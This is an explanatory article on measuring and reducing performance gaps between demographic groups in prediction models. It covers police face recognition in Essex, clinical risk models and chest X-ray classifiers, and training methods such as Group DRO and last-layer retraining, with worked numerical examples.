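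Essex Police attributes all four of its recorded false alerts to poor-quality watchlist images. But Jennings describes the image behind the 23 August alert as reasonable in quality and the file for the missing child as well above the recommended size. The supplier has since changed the system so that it rejects watchlist photographs with faces less than 100 pixels wide and searches for a match only once a passer-by's face reaches 60 pixels, up from 50.

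Paul Taylor, the police chief scientific adviser, advised the force against a threshold below 50 except in exceptional cases, and against one above 55 because the system would miss more offenders. Lowering the threshold from 55 to 51 would raise identifications by 1.7%, but Taylor doubted that this was worth an increase of 0.23% in false alarms. Those percentages match the laboratory's results for its watchlist of 180,000. On a list of 2,000, the increase in false alarms would be about a ninetieth as large, or roughly one extra false alarm per 39,000 faces. Bland and Verrey had suggested a threshold below 55, but the force kept it at 55.

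The local data ethics committee advised the force not to ignore either study, to ask the two teams together why their results differed, and to plan regular tests suited to the people of Essex, according to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025). Regular testing matters all the more because Corsight said it had altered the algorithm to reduce the disparity, so the published results may not describe the software now in use.

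Deployments resumed in April 2026. Biometric Update reports that the force then scanned 353,000 faces in 22 deployments, which led to 173 alerts, 57 arrests and no false matches. By the rule of three, the true rate of false alerts could still be as high as 1 in 118,000. The upper limit is much higher for a minority, because fewer of its members were scanned. If one face in 20 belonged to a Black person, the rate for Black people could be as high as 1 in 5,900.

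From earlier records, Jennings counts four false alerts among 2,586,230 faces scanned in 76 deployments, far fewer than the 45 or so that the laboratory's estimate of 1 in 57,000 would predict. That estimate is very uncertain, and it may not fit the crowds in Essex because more than a quarter of the laboratory's participants were Black. The force's website gives only 108,000 faces for the same deployments, which is probably an error, since cameras scanned 39,401 faces on a single day in October 2024.

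Even complete records of alerts can't show whether the system misses some groups more often, because they leave out wanted people who walk past undetected. Measuring that requires a test with people who are known to be present. Essex Police examined its past deployments and found no disparity in what happened after an alert. But the force doesn't routinely record the demographic make-up of its watchlists, so it can't tell whether the people who set off alerts are representative of those it was looking for.

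### Why rankings of subgroups are unstable

Essex had six ethnic and gender groups to compare. Hospitals that group patients by combinations of age, sex and illness can have more than a hundred subgroups, and may want to rank them to decide which need attention. Chance has a large effect on which subgroup ranks last. Suppose a model catches 90% of cases in every one of 100 subgroups, and a tester measures it on 100 cases from each. The standard error of each result is 3 percentage points, so the lowest result will typically be about 82% or 83%. If the tester measured that subgroup again on new cases, its result would probably return to around 90%.

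Adu Bonsu (2026), in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity in clinical*, tried to rank 158 subgroups of intensive-care patients using an index. The index combined each subgroup's death rate with the difference in AUC between two models that predicted which patients would die in hospital. A high score marked subgroups where the choice of model mattered most and the outcomes were worst.

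The ranking had almost no relation to the differences in AUC between the models on a separate set of about 50,000 patients (rank correlation 0.032). This is a reason for caution about rankings in general, but chance was not the only cause of the mismatch. The index included death rates and the comparison did not, so the two rankings would have differed somewhat anyway. The study also ranked disagreement between models, and a ranking of one model's errors might be more stable.

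Small subgroups are probably a large part of the problem. Adu Bonsu calculated that only 57 of 156 subgroups had enough patients to detect a meaningful difference. Those 57 included 75% of the subgroups defined by one trait, 31% of those defined by two and none of those defined by three, so the results for intersectional subgroups are the least reliable.

The usual formulas add to the problem because they are unreliable for small groups. In Adu Bonsu's simulations, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 91.4% of the time for groups of ten. Tests for a difference were much less reliable. With 25 patients and no real difference between the models, they falsely indicated one 60.6% of the time, about twice as often as the formula predicted.

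Heart patients aged 80 or over ranked first, with an index of 0.31, but there were only 581 of them and the interval was wide, from 0.22 to 0.40. The index for all 3,386 heart patients was lower, at 0.19, with an interval of 0.16 to 0.22. Heart patients as a whole were the only subgroup with both a clear difference between the models and enough patients to detect it reliably. A hospital would do better to investigate this whole group, then collect new cases from those aged 80 or over to check their result.

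## When does a difference in performance show that the model is at fault?

A gap in error rates between groups shows a fault in the model if a better model could have closed it using the same information about each person. The gap alone doesn't show this, because when a disease is more common in one group than in another, even a model whose risk estimates are all correct will usually make errors at different rates in the two groups.

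### A gap with no mistake behind it

Suppose a model estimates people's risk of a disease from their age, and its estimates are exactly right. In both group A and group B, the true risk is 0.6 for older people and 0.2 for younger people. The model flags everyone with a risk above 0.5. Half of group A is older, but only a fifth of group B is. The table shows what happens to 1,000 people from each group.

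| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Healthy, flagged | 200 | 80 |
| Ill, not flagged | 100 | 160 |
| Healthy, not flagged | 400 | 640 |
| Sensitivity | 300 / 400 = 75% | 120 / 280 = 43% |
| False positive rate | 200 / 600 = 33% | 80 / 720 = 11% |

The model misses a quarter of the ill people in group A and more than half of those in group B. Most of the ill people in group B are young, and nothing in the data distinguishes them from healthy young people. The AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, also differs (0.71 in group A and 0.66 in group B).

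Group A has both a higher sensitivity and a higher false positive rate. The chest X-ray model tested by Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues also had higher rates of both for Black patients than for White patients. Enlarged hearts may have been more common among the Black patients, or the model may have overestimated their risk. A tester would have to check calibration in each group to find out which.

### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

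If a model is calibrated, the average score in a group equals the share of the group who are ill. Call that share p. If two groups had equal error rates at every threshold, ill people would have the same average score in both groups, x, and healthy people would have the same average score in both, y. In each group, then:

p × x + (1 − p) × y = p

This rearranges to y = p × (1 − x + y). If p differs between the groups but x and y don't, the equation can hold for both only if 1 − x + y is zero. Then y is 0 and x is 1, so the model would have to predict perfectly. When a disease is more common in one group, an imperfect model therefore can't be calibrated in both groups and also have equal error rates at every threshold, though the rates might still be equal at one threshold.

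In *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, Neher and Wolfson (2026) cite a 2016 paper by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues for this kind of conflict, and argue that the choice of measure should depend on how doctors will use the model. *KAISEN* (2026), which describes an auditing method and tries it on artificial patient records, suggests starting from the more harmful error. For a model that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital, it gives priority to making the share of missed cases equal across groups.

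Forcing error rates to be equal can leave both groups worse off. In the age example, a hospital could do it by ignoring a random third of the older people in group A and flagging a random eighth of the younger people in group B. Sensitivity would then be 50% and the false positive rate 22% in both groups. A threshold of 0.5 implies that catching one case is worth one false alarm, so the benefit to a group is the number of cases caught minus the number of false alarms. Per 1,000 people, this benefit would fall from 100 to 67 in group A and from 40 to −20 in group B, which would be better off with no model.

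This measure is called net benefit. THIS Institute's *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* proposes calculating it for each group. It also warns that attempts to make algorithms fair often worsen results for the groups the algorithms had served well, without improving results for the other groups.

Equal false positive rates can also mean that a model rarely flags anyone. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026) tested ways of balancing the training data for models that predict deaths in hospital. One method, reweighting, brought the false positive rate close to zero for every ethnic group, gender and type of insurance. A tester who compared only false positive rates would have chosen the reweighted model, even though it missed the most deaths. Its median sensitivity in the ethnic groups fell to between about 15% and 45%, compared with roughly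 70% to 96% for the original model and the other methods.

### Four ways groups can differ

Pfohl and colleagues, a team led by Google researchers, work out what performance gaps between groups to expect from the best possible model. They use causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The arrow runs from the model's inputs to the outcome if the inputs cause the outcome, as smoking causes cancer, and from the outcome to the inputs if the inputs are signs of it, such as a shadow on an X-ray. The diagrams link group membership to the inputs or the outcome through unrecorded causes that vary between groups, rather than treating race or sex as a direct cause.

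The table shows the four simplest cases, and what to expect from the best model that doesn't use group membership.

| Name | What differs between groups | Calibrated in each group? | Equal error rates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of inputs, such as age | Yes | Not in general |
| Outcome shift | The risk for people with the same inputs | Not in general | Not in general |
| Label shift | How common the disease is, but not its signs | Not in general | Yes |
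| Presentation shift | The signs of the disease, but not how common it is | Not in general | Not in general |

The age example is a covariate shift. Under label shift, a model can have equal error rates across groups and still give wrong estimates. Suppose two groups are the same size, and in both a scan looks abnormal in 80% of ill people and 20% of healthy people. Half of group A and a tenth of group B are ill, the frequencies Pfohl and colleagues used in a simulation. A model that sees only the scan will estimate a 63% risk of illness for everyone whose scan is abnormal. At a threshold of 50%, its sensitivity will be 80% and its false positive rate 20% in both groups.

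The true risk after an abnormal scan is 80% in group A and 31% in group B, so more than two thirds of the people flagged in group B are healthy. A disaggregated evaluation of error rates would not reveal this problem. Adding group membership to the inputs would correct both estimates, but no one in group B would then reach the threshold, so sensitivity there would fall to zero. The model would look far less fair even though its estimates had improved. If doctors think a 31% risk deserves a follow-up, lowering the threshold would allow it while keeping the estimates correct.

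In all four cases, the best model that uses group membership is calibrated in every group, but this does not guarantee equal error rates.

### Checks for finding the cause

Pfohl and colleagues recommend adding a weighted comparison to the usual subgroup results. The tester picks a factor that might explain the gap, reweights the whole population to match the subgroup on that factor, and measures performance again. To match group B in the age example, the tester gives each older person a weight of 200/700 and each younger person a weight of 800/1,300, which are the shares of each age group who belong to group B. The reweighted population has a sensitivity of 43%, the same as group B, so age explains the whole gap.

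Testers can check different explanations for a performance gap by matching people across groups on different variables. Matching on the inputs tests whether people with the same inputs have the same risk in each group, and matching on the outcome tests for label shift. If a gap remains after matching on the model's score, the same score corresponds to different risks in different groups, which is a calibration problem. Testers can also train one model with group membership and one without. If group membership improves the predictions, the other inputs don't capture everything that differs between the groups.

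Pfohl and colleagues tried these checks on census survey data from California. One model predicted whether each of about 950,000 working adults earned more than $50,000 a year. Another predicted which of about 730,000 people on low incomes had public health insurance. For insurance, adding race and ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group, and the other inputs didn't generally explain the gaps in performance between groups. For income, adding race and ethnicity helped less, and the other inputs explained more of the gaps. So the two tasks call for different responses, even though both models perform unequally.

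The income model was also miscalibrated for a small group that combined American Indians, Alaska Natives and Pacific Islanders, and adding race and ethnicity didn't fix this fault. A separate model trained only on that group reduced the miscalibration. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the group made up too little of the shared training data.

A bad model can pass these checks. Suppose the model in the age example had seen few older people in training and gave them random scores. It would work equally badly for older people in both groups, so matching on age would still explain the gap, even though more data on older people would improve the model. Calibration is not enough either. A model that gave everyone in group B the group's average risk of 28% would be calibrated for that group but would never flag anyone in it.

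A model is most clearly at fault when another model does better with the same inputs. In the British police tests, Idemia's face recognition algorithm could avoid all errors on the same photographs that Cognitec's was tested on, so Cognitec's gaps were avoidable. Fault is rarely this clear in medical predictions, because nobody knows how accurately a perfect model could predict next year's deaths.

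*Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms* (2026) studied models that predict death within a year of a heart transplant and found that AUC differed between groups by 0.030 to 0.069. Death rates among White, Black and Hispanic patients differed by less than half a percentage point, so they can't explain the differences in AUC between those groups.

But the models may not be at fault, because AUC also depends on how widely risks vary within a group. If half of one group has a 0.6 risk of death and half has a 0.2 risk, a perfectly calibrated model will have an AUC of 0.71. If the risks in a second group are 0.5 and 0.3, the AUC will be 0.60, even though 40% of each group will die. Only 3 of 112 calibration tests on the transplant models reached significance, fewer than the five or six expected by chance, so the tests gave little sign of a fault.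 Two of the three concerned IMPACT, the only model that used race and sex as inputs.

### Records that leave people out

These checks all assume that the test data represent the people the model will serve. Pfohl and colleagues simulated records that violate this assumption. Healthy people in both groups had an 80% chance of being included, but ill people had a 50% chance in one group and a 25% chance in the other.

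Among people in the records whose true risk is 40%, only 29% of the first group and 17% of the second would be ill. A model trained on these records with group membership as an input would learn those figures. It would look perfectly calibrated in any test on the same records, and matching people on their scores would not reveal the error. In use, it would underestimate everyone's risk, especially the second group's.

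Selection does less damage if it depends only on illness, because all groups' estimates are then wrong in the same way. In another of the team's simulations, the records included 80% of ill people and 40% of healthy people, so anyone with a true risk of 40% would appear to have a 57% risk. A tester who knew how common the disease really was could correct that error. Testers need outside information, such as a survey of people who never went to hospital, to learn which kind of selection took place.

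### Ranking people within and between groups

A subgroup's AUC measures only how well the model ranks members of that subgroup against one another, but hospitals usually rank all their patients together. Suppose an ill patient in group A scores 0.9 and a healthy one 0.7, while an ill patient in group B scores 0.5 and a healthy one 0.3. The AUC is a perfect 1 in each group. A treatment programme that took the two highest-scoring patients would take both from group A, including the healthy one, and turn away the ill patient in group B.

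Cross-group AUC, the chance that a random case from one group scores above a random non-case from another, detects this problem. In this example, it is 0 for cases in group B against non-cases in group A, and 1 for cases in group A against non-cases in group B. The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of groups, and five groups produce 25 figures. *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single figure for each group, the group-level AUC. It uses every pair of a case and a non-case in which at least one person belongs to the group.

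Researchers compared two measures of performance on PREVENT, an equation that American doctors use to estimate the risk of heart disease, using the records of 166,088 patients. The ordinary AUC was almost the same for Hispanic patients (0.781) and non-Hispanic patients (0.777), but the group-level AUC was lower for Hispanic patients (0.710) than for non-Hispanic patients (0.785).

These results are hard to interpret because a closely related measure, the concordance index, gave the opposite result. The concordance index measures how often the person who fell ill sooner had the higher predicted risk. Its group-level version was 0.841 for Hispanic patients and 0.775 for the others. Of the three racial groups compared, Asian patients had the lowest group-level AUC but the highest group-level concordance index.

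Since fewer than 2% of patients developed the disease, both measures mostly compare patients who developed it with patients who didn't. The concordance index leaves out pairs in which the healthy patient's records ended before the other patient developed the disease, so differences in follow-up could matter, but they would have to be large to reverse the order. The figures need checking before a hospital uses them to decide which patients PREVENT works poorly for.

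The group-level AUC also doesn't show which group the model ranks too low. In the four-patient example, it is 0.67 for both groups. Even a large difference in cross-group AUC doesn't prove that the model is at fault. The perfectly calibrated model in the age example has a cross-group AUC of 0.82 for cases in group A against non-cases in group B, but 0.55 for cases in group B against non-cases in group A.

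The overall AUC is not an average of the groups' AUCs because it also includes pairs of people from different groups, as *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) explains. In the four-patient example, three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the overall AUC is 0.75 even though each group's is 1. The overall AUC can also overstate how well a model ranks people within each group. If half of group A and a tenth of group B are ill, a model that uses only group membership will have an overall AUC of 0.74, but an AUC of 0.5 within each group. When a model moves to a hospital with a different mix of groups, its overall AUC can fall even if its AUC doesn't fall within any group.

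Like overall accuracy, overall sensitivity is a weighted average of the groups' values, but the weights are the number of cases in each group, not the number of people. In the age example, overall sensitivity is 420/680, or 62%, not the 59% midway between 75% and 43%.

The odds ratio for a whole population may not be an average of the odds ratios for its subgroups, according to *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023), a paper on measuring the effects of treatments. Suppose a model flags 80% of women and 50% of men at one hospital, and 50% of women and 20% of men at another. The odds ratio is 4 at each. If each hospital has half of the women and half of the men, the model flags 65% of women and 35% of men overall, and the odds ratio falls to 3.4. The difference between the percentages of women and men flagged is 30 points at each hospital and overall.

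### Harm without a faulty model

The model in the age example misses 160 ill people in group B, even though its estimates are the best possible from age alone. But using age alone was a choice. Suppose a blood test could split the younger people into a quarter with a risk of 0.65 and three quarters with a risk of 0.05. Adding the test would raise sensitivity from 75% to 95% in group A and from 43% to 89% in group B, narrowing the gap from 32 percentage points to 6. False positive rates would also rise, to 41% in group A and 21% in group B, but the net benefit would increase in both groups, and more in group B.

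The groups' risks may themselves result from injustice. Pfohl and colleagues note that differences in social conditions contribute to differences in health between racial and ethnic groups, so a model can be accurate because it reproduces those inequalities. They limit their argument to cases where accurate prediction for every group serves the goal of fairness, and stress that fairness depends on how people use a model. Correct estimates might narrow a gap in health if a health service used them to offer more care to people at high risk, but might widen it if an insurer used them to set prices.

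Accurate prediction doesn't make a system fair if the target is wrong, as it was in the health-cost algorithm. In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) argue that an audit that starts after an institution has set a system's goal may certify an unequal policy. They want auditors to ask who chose the goal, who gains from it and who can contest the results.

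Even with the right target, catching a case may help one group more than another. *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness* (2026) compares giving everyone cholesterol-lowering treatment with using a heart-risk model, SCORE2, to decide who gets it. With equal numbers of women and men, the option with the higher overall net benefit is the wrong choice only if treating a case helps men more than 2.156 times as much as it helps women. Few evaluations consider such questions. A review in *The Lancet Digital Health* found 63 measures of fairness, only one of which concerned clinical usefulness, according to the article *Fairness gaps persist in clinical AI metrics*.

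A hospital should also compare the model with the care that each group gets now. If doctors already catch 60% of the ill people in group B, replacing their judgement with the age-based model would leave more of those people undiagnosed, however well calibrated the model is. The hospital could have doctors keep checking everyone the model doesn't flag. If that isn't feasible, it may be better not to use the model.

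## Can training methods close the gaps?

Changes to training can narrow the gaps between groups, and sometimes nearly remove them when the test data come from the same place as the training data. These changes work best when a model relies on a shortcut or was trained on too few examples of one answer, such as "healthy". But the improvement often doesn't carry over to another hospital, and the gaps can narrow partly because the model gets worse for people it used to serve well.

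### Adding examples

The simplest remedy is to train the model on more examples from the group it performs poorly on. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022), an early comparison of remedies in medical imaging, cites evidence that removing a group's images from the training data often makes a model worse for that group. Gulamali and colleagues added more real X-rays from underserved groups and narrowed the gaps. Developers who have no more real examples can oversample, which means repeating the examples they have or generating artificial ones.

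In *Assessing the Impact of Sociodemographic Factors on Artificial Intelligence Models*, Liu, Garg and colleagues (2026) tried oversampling at the Mayo Clinic. Their models used five years of medical records to predict who would be diagnosed with dementia in the following year. They trained four common types of model on each of two sets of records from Olmsted County, Minnesota, one covering 3,041 people and the other 19,572. The balanced error rate, which is the average of the false positive and false negative rates, was generally higher for poorer people.

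The team measured poverty in several ways, with very different counts. In the smaller set, 652 people counted as poor by the features of their homes, 774 by their neighbourhood's rank within the state, and only 129 by its rank within the country. For each measure, the team generated artificial patients until the poorer group was as large as the richer one. The program creates each artificial patient by taking a real one, finding similar patients, and generating a record with values between theirs.

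Balancing the data by one measure tended to narrow the gap on that measure but sometimes widened the gap on another. Overall performance often fell slightly. The best results came from balancing the smaller dataset by housing, which improved three of the four model types for both richer and poorer people.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a measure of someone's own home may be more useful than one of their neighbourhood. The size of the groups may also matter, because oversampling gives a group's records more weight without adding new information about the group. To match the richer group, each person who counted as poor by housing had to represent about four people, while each of the 129 had to represent about 23. Only 35 of the 129 developed dementia, so the artificial dementia patients were variations on at most 35 people.

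### Reweighting and protecting the worst group

Reweighting has a similar effect without creating any records. It multiplies each example's training loss, which measures how wrong the model's answer is, by a weight that is larger for smaller groups. If the weights are inversely proportional to group size, every group has the same total weight.

Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) goes further and minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worst. If θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers and L_g(θ) for its average loss on group g, the objective is:

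minimize over θ: the maximum over groups g of L_g(θ)

The table compares the three objectives on invented models, where group B makes up 1% of the training data.

| | Loss, group A | Loss, group B | Ordinary average | Average with equal weights | Worst group's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.206 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Model 2 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.253 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Model 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.450 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

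Ordinary training would select model 1, reweighting model 2, and group DRO model 3. Group DRO would make performance much worse for group A while improving it by a smaller amount for group B.

A program can't easily minimize a maximum directly, so Group DRO gives each group a weight and keeps adjusting it. The program multiplies each group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is the step size, then rescales the weights to add up to 1 (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025, *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*).

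Suppose two groups have equal weights of 0.5 and losses of 0.2 and 0.8, and the step size is 1. The new weights before rescaling are 0.5 × e^0.2 = 0.61 and 0.5 × e^0.8 = 1.11. Dividing each by their sum, 1.72, gives 0.35 and 0.65. The model then trains on the reweighted losses, so the second group's errors have more influence on training. If the losses didn't change, another update would make the weights 0.23 and 0.77. In practice, the program updates one randomly chosen group at a time.

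Group DRO can work very well when a model relies on a shortcut. Jo and colleagues report that for recognising blond hair in CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy from 47.7% to 89.3%, while average accuracy fell from 94.9% to 92.6%. On the Waterbirds pictures, it raised worst-group accuracy from 62.6% to 90.6%, while average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 92.7%.

These results depend on the members of a small group looking the same in training and in use. When the team trained on blond men without glasses and tested on blond men with glasses, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was only 59.8%.

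The team's own method also trains the model to withstand small changes to each example's internal features. It allows larger changes in smaller groups, in inverse proportion to the square root of the group's size. In Waterbirds, the changes can be about eight times as large in the smallest group as in the largest. The method scored 72.1% on the blond men with glasses, better than Group DRO but far below its own 90.4% on the ordinary test.

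### Retraining only the last layer

The earlier layers of a neural network turn an image into a list of features, and the last layer combines those features into an answer. A model that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the right features but given them too little weight. A bird classifier, for example, may have features for both beaks and water.

Deep feature reweighting takes advantage of this, as *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains. Developers retrain only the last layer, using data with equal numbers of examples from each group. If water birds appear equally often on land and water, the background no longer helps to predict the answer, and the new last layer can learn to ignore it. The method can't help if the earlier layers never learned to recognise beaks.

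### Which problems these methods solve

In 2023, Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models to compare 20 methods on 12 datasets. In their main comparison, the methods had no information about each example's group, so those that normally balance groups balanced the possible answers instead. Methods that retrain the last layer did best. The strongest raised average worst-group accuracy across the datasets from 59.9% to 66.2%.

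The benefit depended on the problem. The table shows the average change in worst-group accuracy, in percentage points, when the team balanced the data for only one part of the network.

| Main problem in the training data | Balancing the earlier layers | Balancing the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| A shortcut | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| One answer is rare | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Some groups are scarce | +1.1 | 0.0 |
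| Some groups are missing | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The methods helped little when groups were scarce in the training data, and gave no useful improvement when groups were missing from it. On MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays where scarcity was the main problem, worst-group accuracy was 68.6% with ordinary training and 68.7% with the best of the other methods.

The largest gain was on the CheXpert X-rays, where worst-group accuracy rose from 41.7% to 75.8%, but this is only weak evidence that the model became fairer. A group in this benchmark is usually a combination of a trait and the correct answer, such as women without disease, so a model that classifies too many healthy people as ill can have very low worst-group accuracy. Resampling to balance the two answers, without any demographic information, raised worst-group accuracy to 74.3%. Most of the gain therefore probably came from reducing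 one kind of error while increasing another. Average accuracy also fell from 88.6% to 79.1% with the best method, according to figures in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*.

Another drawback in the benchmark was that, on several datasets, models with higher worst-group accuracy had lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a model's positive answers that are correct. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 patients are ill, and a model flags 50% of the ill patients and 2% of the healthy ones. If the two groups are ill and healthy patients, its worst-group accuracy is 50%. If a new version flags 80% of the ill patients and 15% of the healthy ones, worst-group accuracy rises to 80%, but precision falls from 74% to 37%.

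Choosing when to stop training also made a large difference. Developers usually save several versions of a model during training and keep the one with the best overall accuracy. In this benchmark, that version's worst-group accuracy was on average 15 percentage points below that of the best available version. Choosing the version that did best on its worst answer category reduced that gap to 1.8 points and doesn't require demographic data.

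### Methods that need fewer group labels

Many developers don't know which group each training example belongs to. Some methods therefore look for examples the model performs poorly on, assuming that many of them come from a badly served group. Just Train Twice, for instance, trains a model, finds the training examples it gets wrong, and trains again with extra copies of them.

Such methods often still need group labels to choose their settings. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* reports that Just Train Twice had a worst-group accuracy of 81.1% on CelebA when developers could use labelled groups to choose its settings, but 48.3% when they had no group labels. Ordinary training scored 57.6%. The two results for Just Train Twice come from different implementations, which could explain part of the difference. On heart patients' records from GRACE, an international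 registry, the method scored 67.2% without group labels, compared with 93.3% for ordinary training.

The paper proposes MARLA, a method that makes a smaller correction to an ordinary model. It gives more weight to examples where the model assigned a low probability to the right answer. It then finds the few combinations of features that vary most among these examples and adjusts the model's answers only along those combinations. This limits how much the correction can disturb predictions that were already good.

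Without group labels, MARLA had the highest worst-group accuracy on five of seven datasets and came within 0.9 percentage points of the best on the other two. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy from 57.6% to 82.8% without lowering the average. On GRACE, worst-group accuracy rose only from 93.3% to 94.2%, which is within the variation between runs. MARLA depends on the original model's features, so it can't supply information that the model never learned.

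ProME, a method from Wang and colleagues, also reduces the need for group labels. It trains the model's features without them, but needs them in a separate dataset to retrain the last layer and choose the final version. During training, ProME compares each example with the average features of its own class and of the other class, splits the examples at the median into an easier half and a harder half, and trains the model to work well on both. It then retrains the last layer of every saved version before choosing one, because a version that performs poorly before retraining may have the best features. ProME raised average worst-group accuracy to 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best competing method with the same access to labels.

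Developers may also know people's traits but not which combinations matter. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity*, use traits such as sex and race to learn overlapping hidden groups, with a separate prediction network for each. The neural version of their method minimizes a mixture of the average loss and the worst hidden group's loss, usually giving the worst group 5% to 10% of the weight. It improved predictions for the worst-served groups on three real datasets. The prediction networks don't receive the sensitive traits, but those traits affect how much each network contributes. A person's race can therefore still change the result, which could matter where the law restricts the use of race.

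### Groups left off the list

Protecting the groups that developers know about can harm one they have overlooked. The table shows an invented example in which a developer has listed groups A and B but doesn't know about group C.

| | Share of people | Loss, ordinary model | Loss, model chosen to protect A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Group B | 10% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Group C (not listed) | 10% | 0.3 | 0.7 |

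Group DRO would select the second model, because that model lowers the worst loss among the listed groups from 0.5 to 0.3. The loss for group C, which is not listed, would rise from 0.3 to 0.7. If the developer had listed group C, Group DRO would have selected the ordinary model.

*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* proves that any population divided into two or more groups contains at least one group whose omission has one of two consequences. Either ordinary training already does as well as possible for the worst-performing remaining group, so Group DRO offers no improvement there, or Group DRO can produce a model that performs worse on the omitted group than an ordinarily trained model. The proof doesn't show that every omitted group suffers, or how often the harm occurs in practice.

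The paper's experiments had mixed results. When developers labelled only the online comments that mentioned one identity, such as being Muslim, Group DRO improved classification for other groups too, raising worst-group accuracy across all identities from 48.0% to between 62.9% and 66.7%.

The heart patients' records gave the opposite result. The researchers tested a method that concentrates on the examples with the highest losses, and measured accuracy for combinations of age and sex. Worst-group accuracy was 88.9% when they chose the method's settings using all those combinations, but 47.5% when they used age alone. Yet it was 88.7% when they used no demographic information, so leaving out sex can't fully explain the drop. The method may also be very sensitive to its settings. Ordinary training kept worst-group accuracy above 91% in all three cases, so it is a safer choice when developers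 can't check a robust method's settings for every relevant group.

### Removing demographic information

Some researchers try to stop a model from using traits such as age and race. Leaving those traits out of the inputs isn't enough for medical images, because a model can often infer them from the picture. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), Yang, Zhang and colleagues studied whether this ability leads to unequal errors. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, covering four diagnostic tasks, four ways of grouping patients and six training methods.

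To measure how much demographic information a model had learned, the researchers froze its features and trained a new last layer to predict patients' age, race or sex. They then compared the result with the gap between groups in missed diagnoses. For the three diseases, this gap was the difference in false negative rates. For the task of recognising a normal X-ray, it was the difference in how often the model called an ill patient healthy.

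Models that predicted demographics more accurately tended to have larger gaps. The correlation between the two was 0.82 for age in the normal X-ray task, 0.71 for race in detecting fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex in detecting a collapsed lung. Some gaps between age groups reached 30 percentage points.

These correlations don't prove that the models used age or race to make a diagnosis. Ribs and hearts look different in older people, so a model may learn features that reveal age while learning to detect disease. The researchers also note that some traits cause disease, as sex does for breast cancer, and that removing all information about them from a model could make its diagnoses worse.

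Several corrections reduced gaps between patient groups when tested on new patients from the same hospital. An ordinary model for detecting enlarged hearts had a gap of 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 or over. Group DRO and adversarial training could each close this gap with little change in overall AUC. In adversarial training, a second network learns to predict the patient's group from the model's features, while the model learns features that make this prediction fail.

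In the normal X-ray task, models with more equal error rates across groups had larger differences in calibration. The correlation between the two gaps ranged from −0.45 for combinations of sex and race to −0.85 for age. This conflict arises whenever a disease is more common in one group and the model is imperfect. Models with more equal error rates also had lower average precision.

### Why a correction can fail at another hospital

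Yang and colleagues next tested the Boston models on X-rays in five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models with a high AUC in Boston tended to have a high AUC elsewhere, but a small gap in Boston did not reliably predict a small gap elsewhere.

The team compared the gaps in Boston with those elsewhere for 16 combinations of task and trait. In five, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three more, the correlation was positive but weak. It was 0.98 for age in detecting fluid around the lungs, but −0.50 for combinations of sex and race in detecting a collapsed lung. The team chose thresholds separately for each dataset, so an outdated threshold is unlikely to explain these failures.

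A correction can fail at a new hospital because error rates may change more for some groups than for others. One model trained at Stanford called ill men and ill women healthy about equally often. On the Boston X-rays, this error became 0.8 percentage points more common for men but 3.9 points more common for women, opening a gap of 3.2 points that no one could have detected from the Stanford results.

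The researchers also compared eight rules for choosing a model when they had data from only one hospital, looking for a better one. They tested the rules across 42 combinations of dataset, task and trait. Choosing the model that had learned the least demographic information led to smaller gaps at other hospitals than choosing the model with the smallest gap at the original hospital. Among the training methods, adversarial training did best on average.

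The evidence for this rule is weaker than its reported p-value of about 10⁻⁹³ suggests. A rank test comparing 42 results with another 42 can't produce a p-value that small. The test must have treated the team's 1,000 random resamples of the results as separate data, and drawing more resamples would have made the p-value even smaller. Only two of the six collections recorded race, so the results for race come from a single move, from Boston to Stanford.

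### Later tests on X-rays

A more direct test is to remove demographic information from a model and see what changes. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, did this with two models that turn X-rays into lists of features. They removed any information about age, race and sex that a linear model could use, then trained small networks to make diagnoses from the remaining features.

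The table shows how much more often the networks called ill patients healthy in the other age groups than in the largest one, which was the comparison group.

| Patients | Features from | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | BiomedCLIP | 16.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Under 40 | RAD-DINO | 13.6 points | 10.1 points |
| 40 to 60 | BiomedCLIP | 8.6 points | 3.5 points |
| 40 to 60 | RAD-DINO | 6.9 points | 5.1 points |
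| 80 and over | BiomedCLIP | −2.7 points | 3.5 points |

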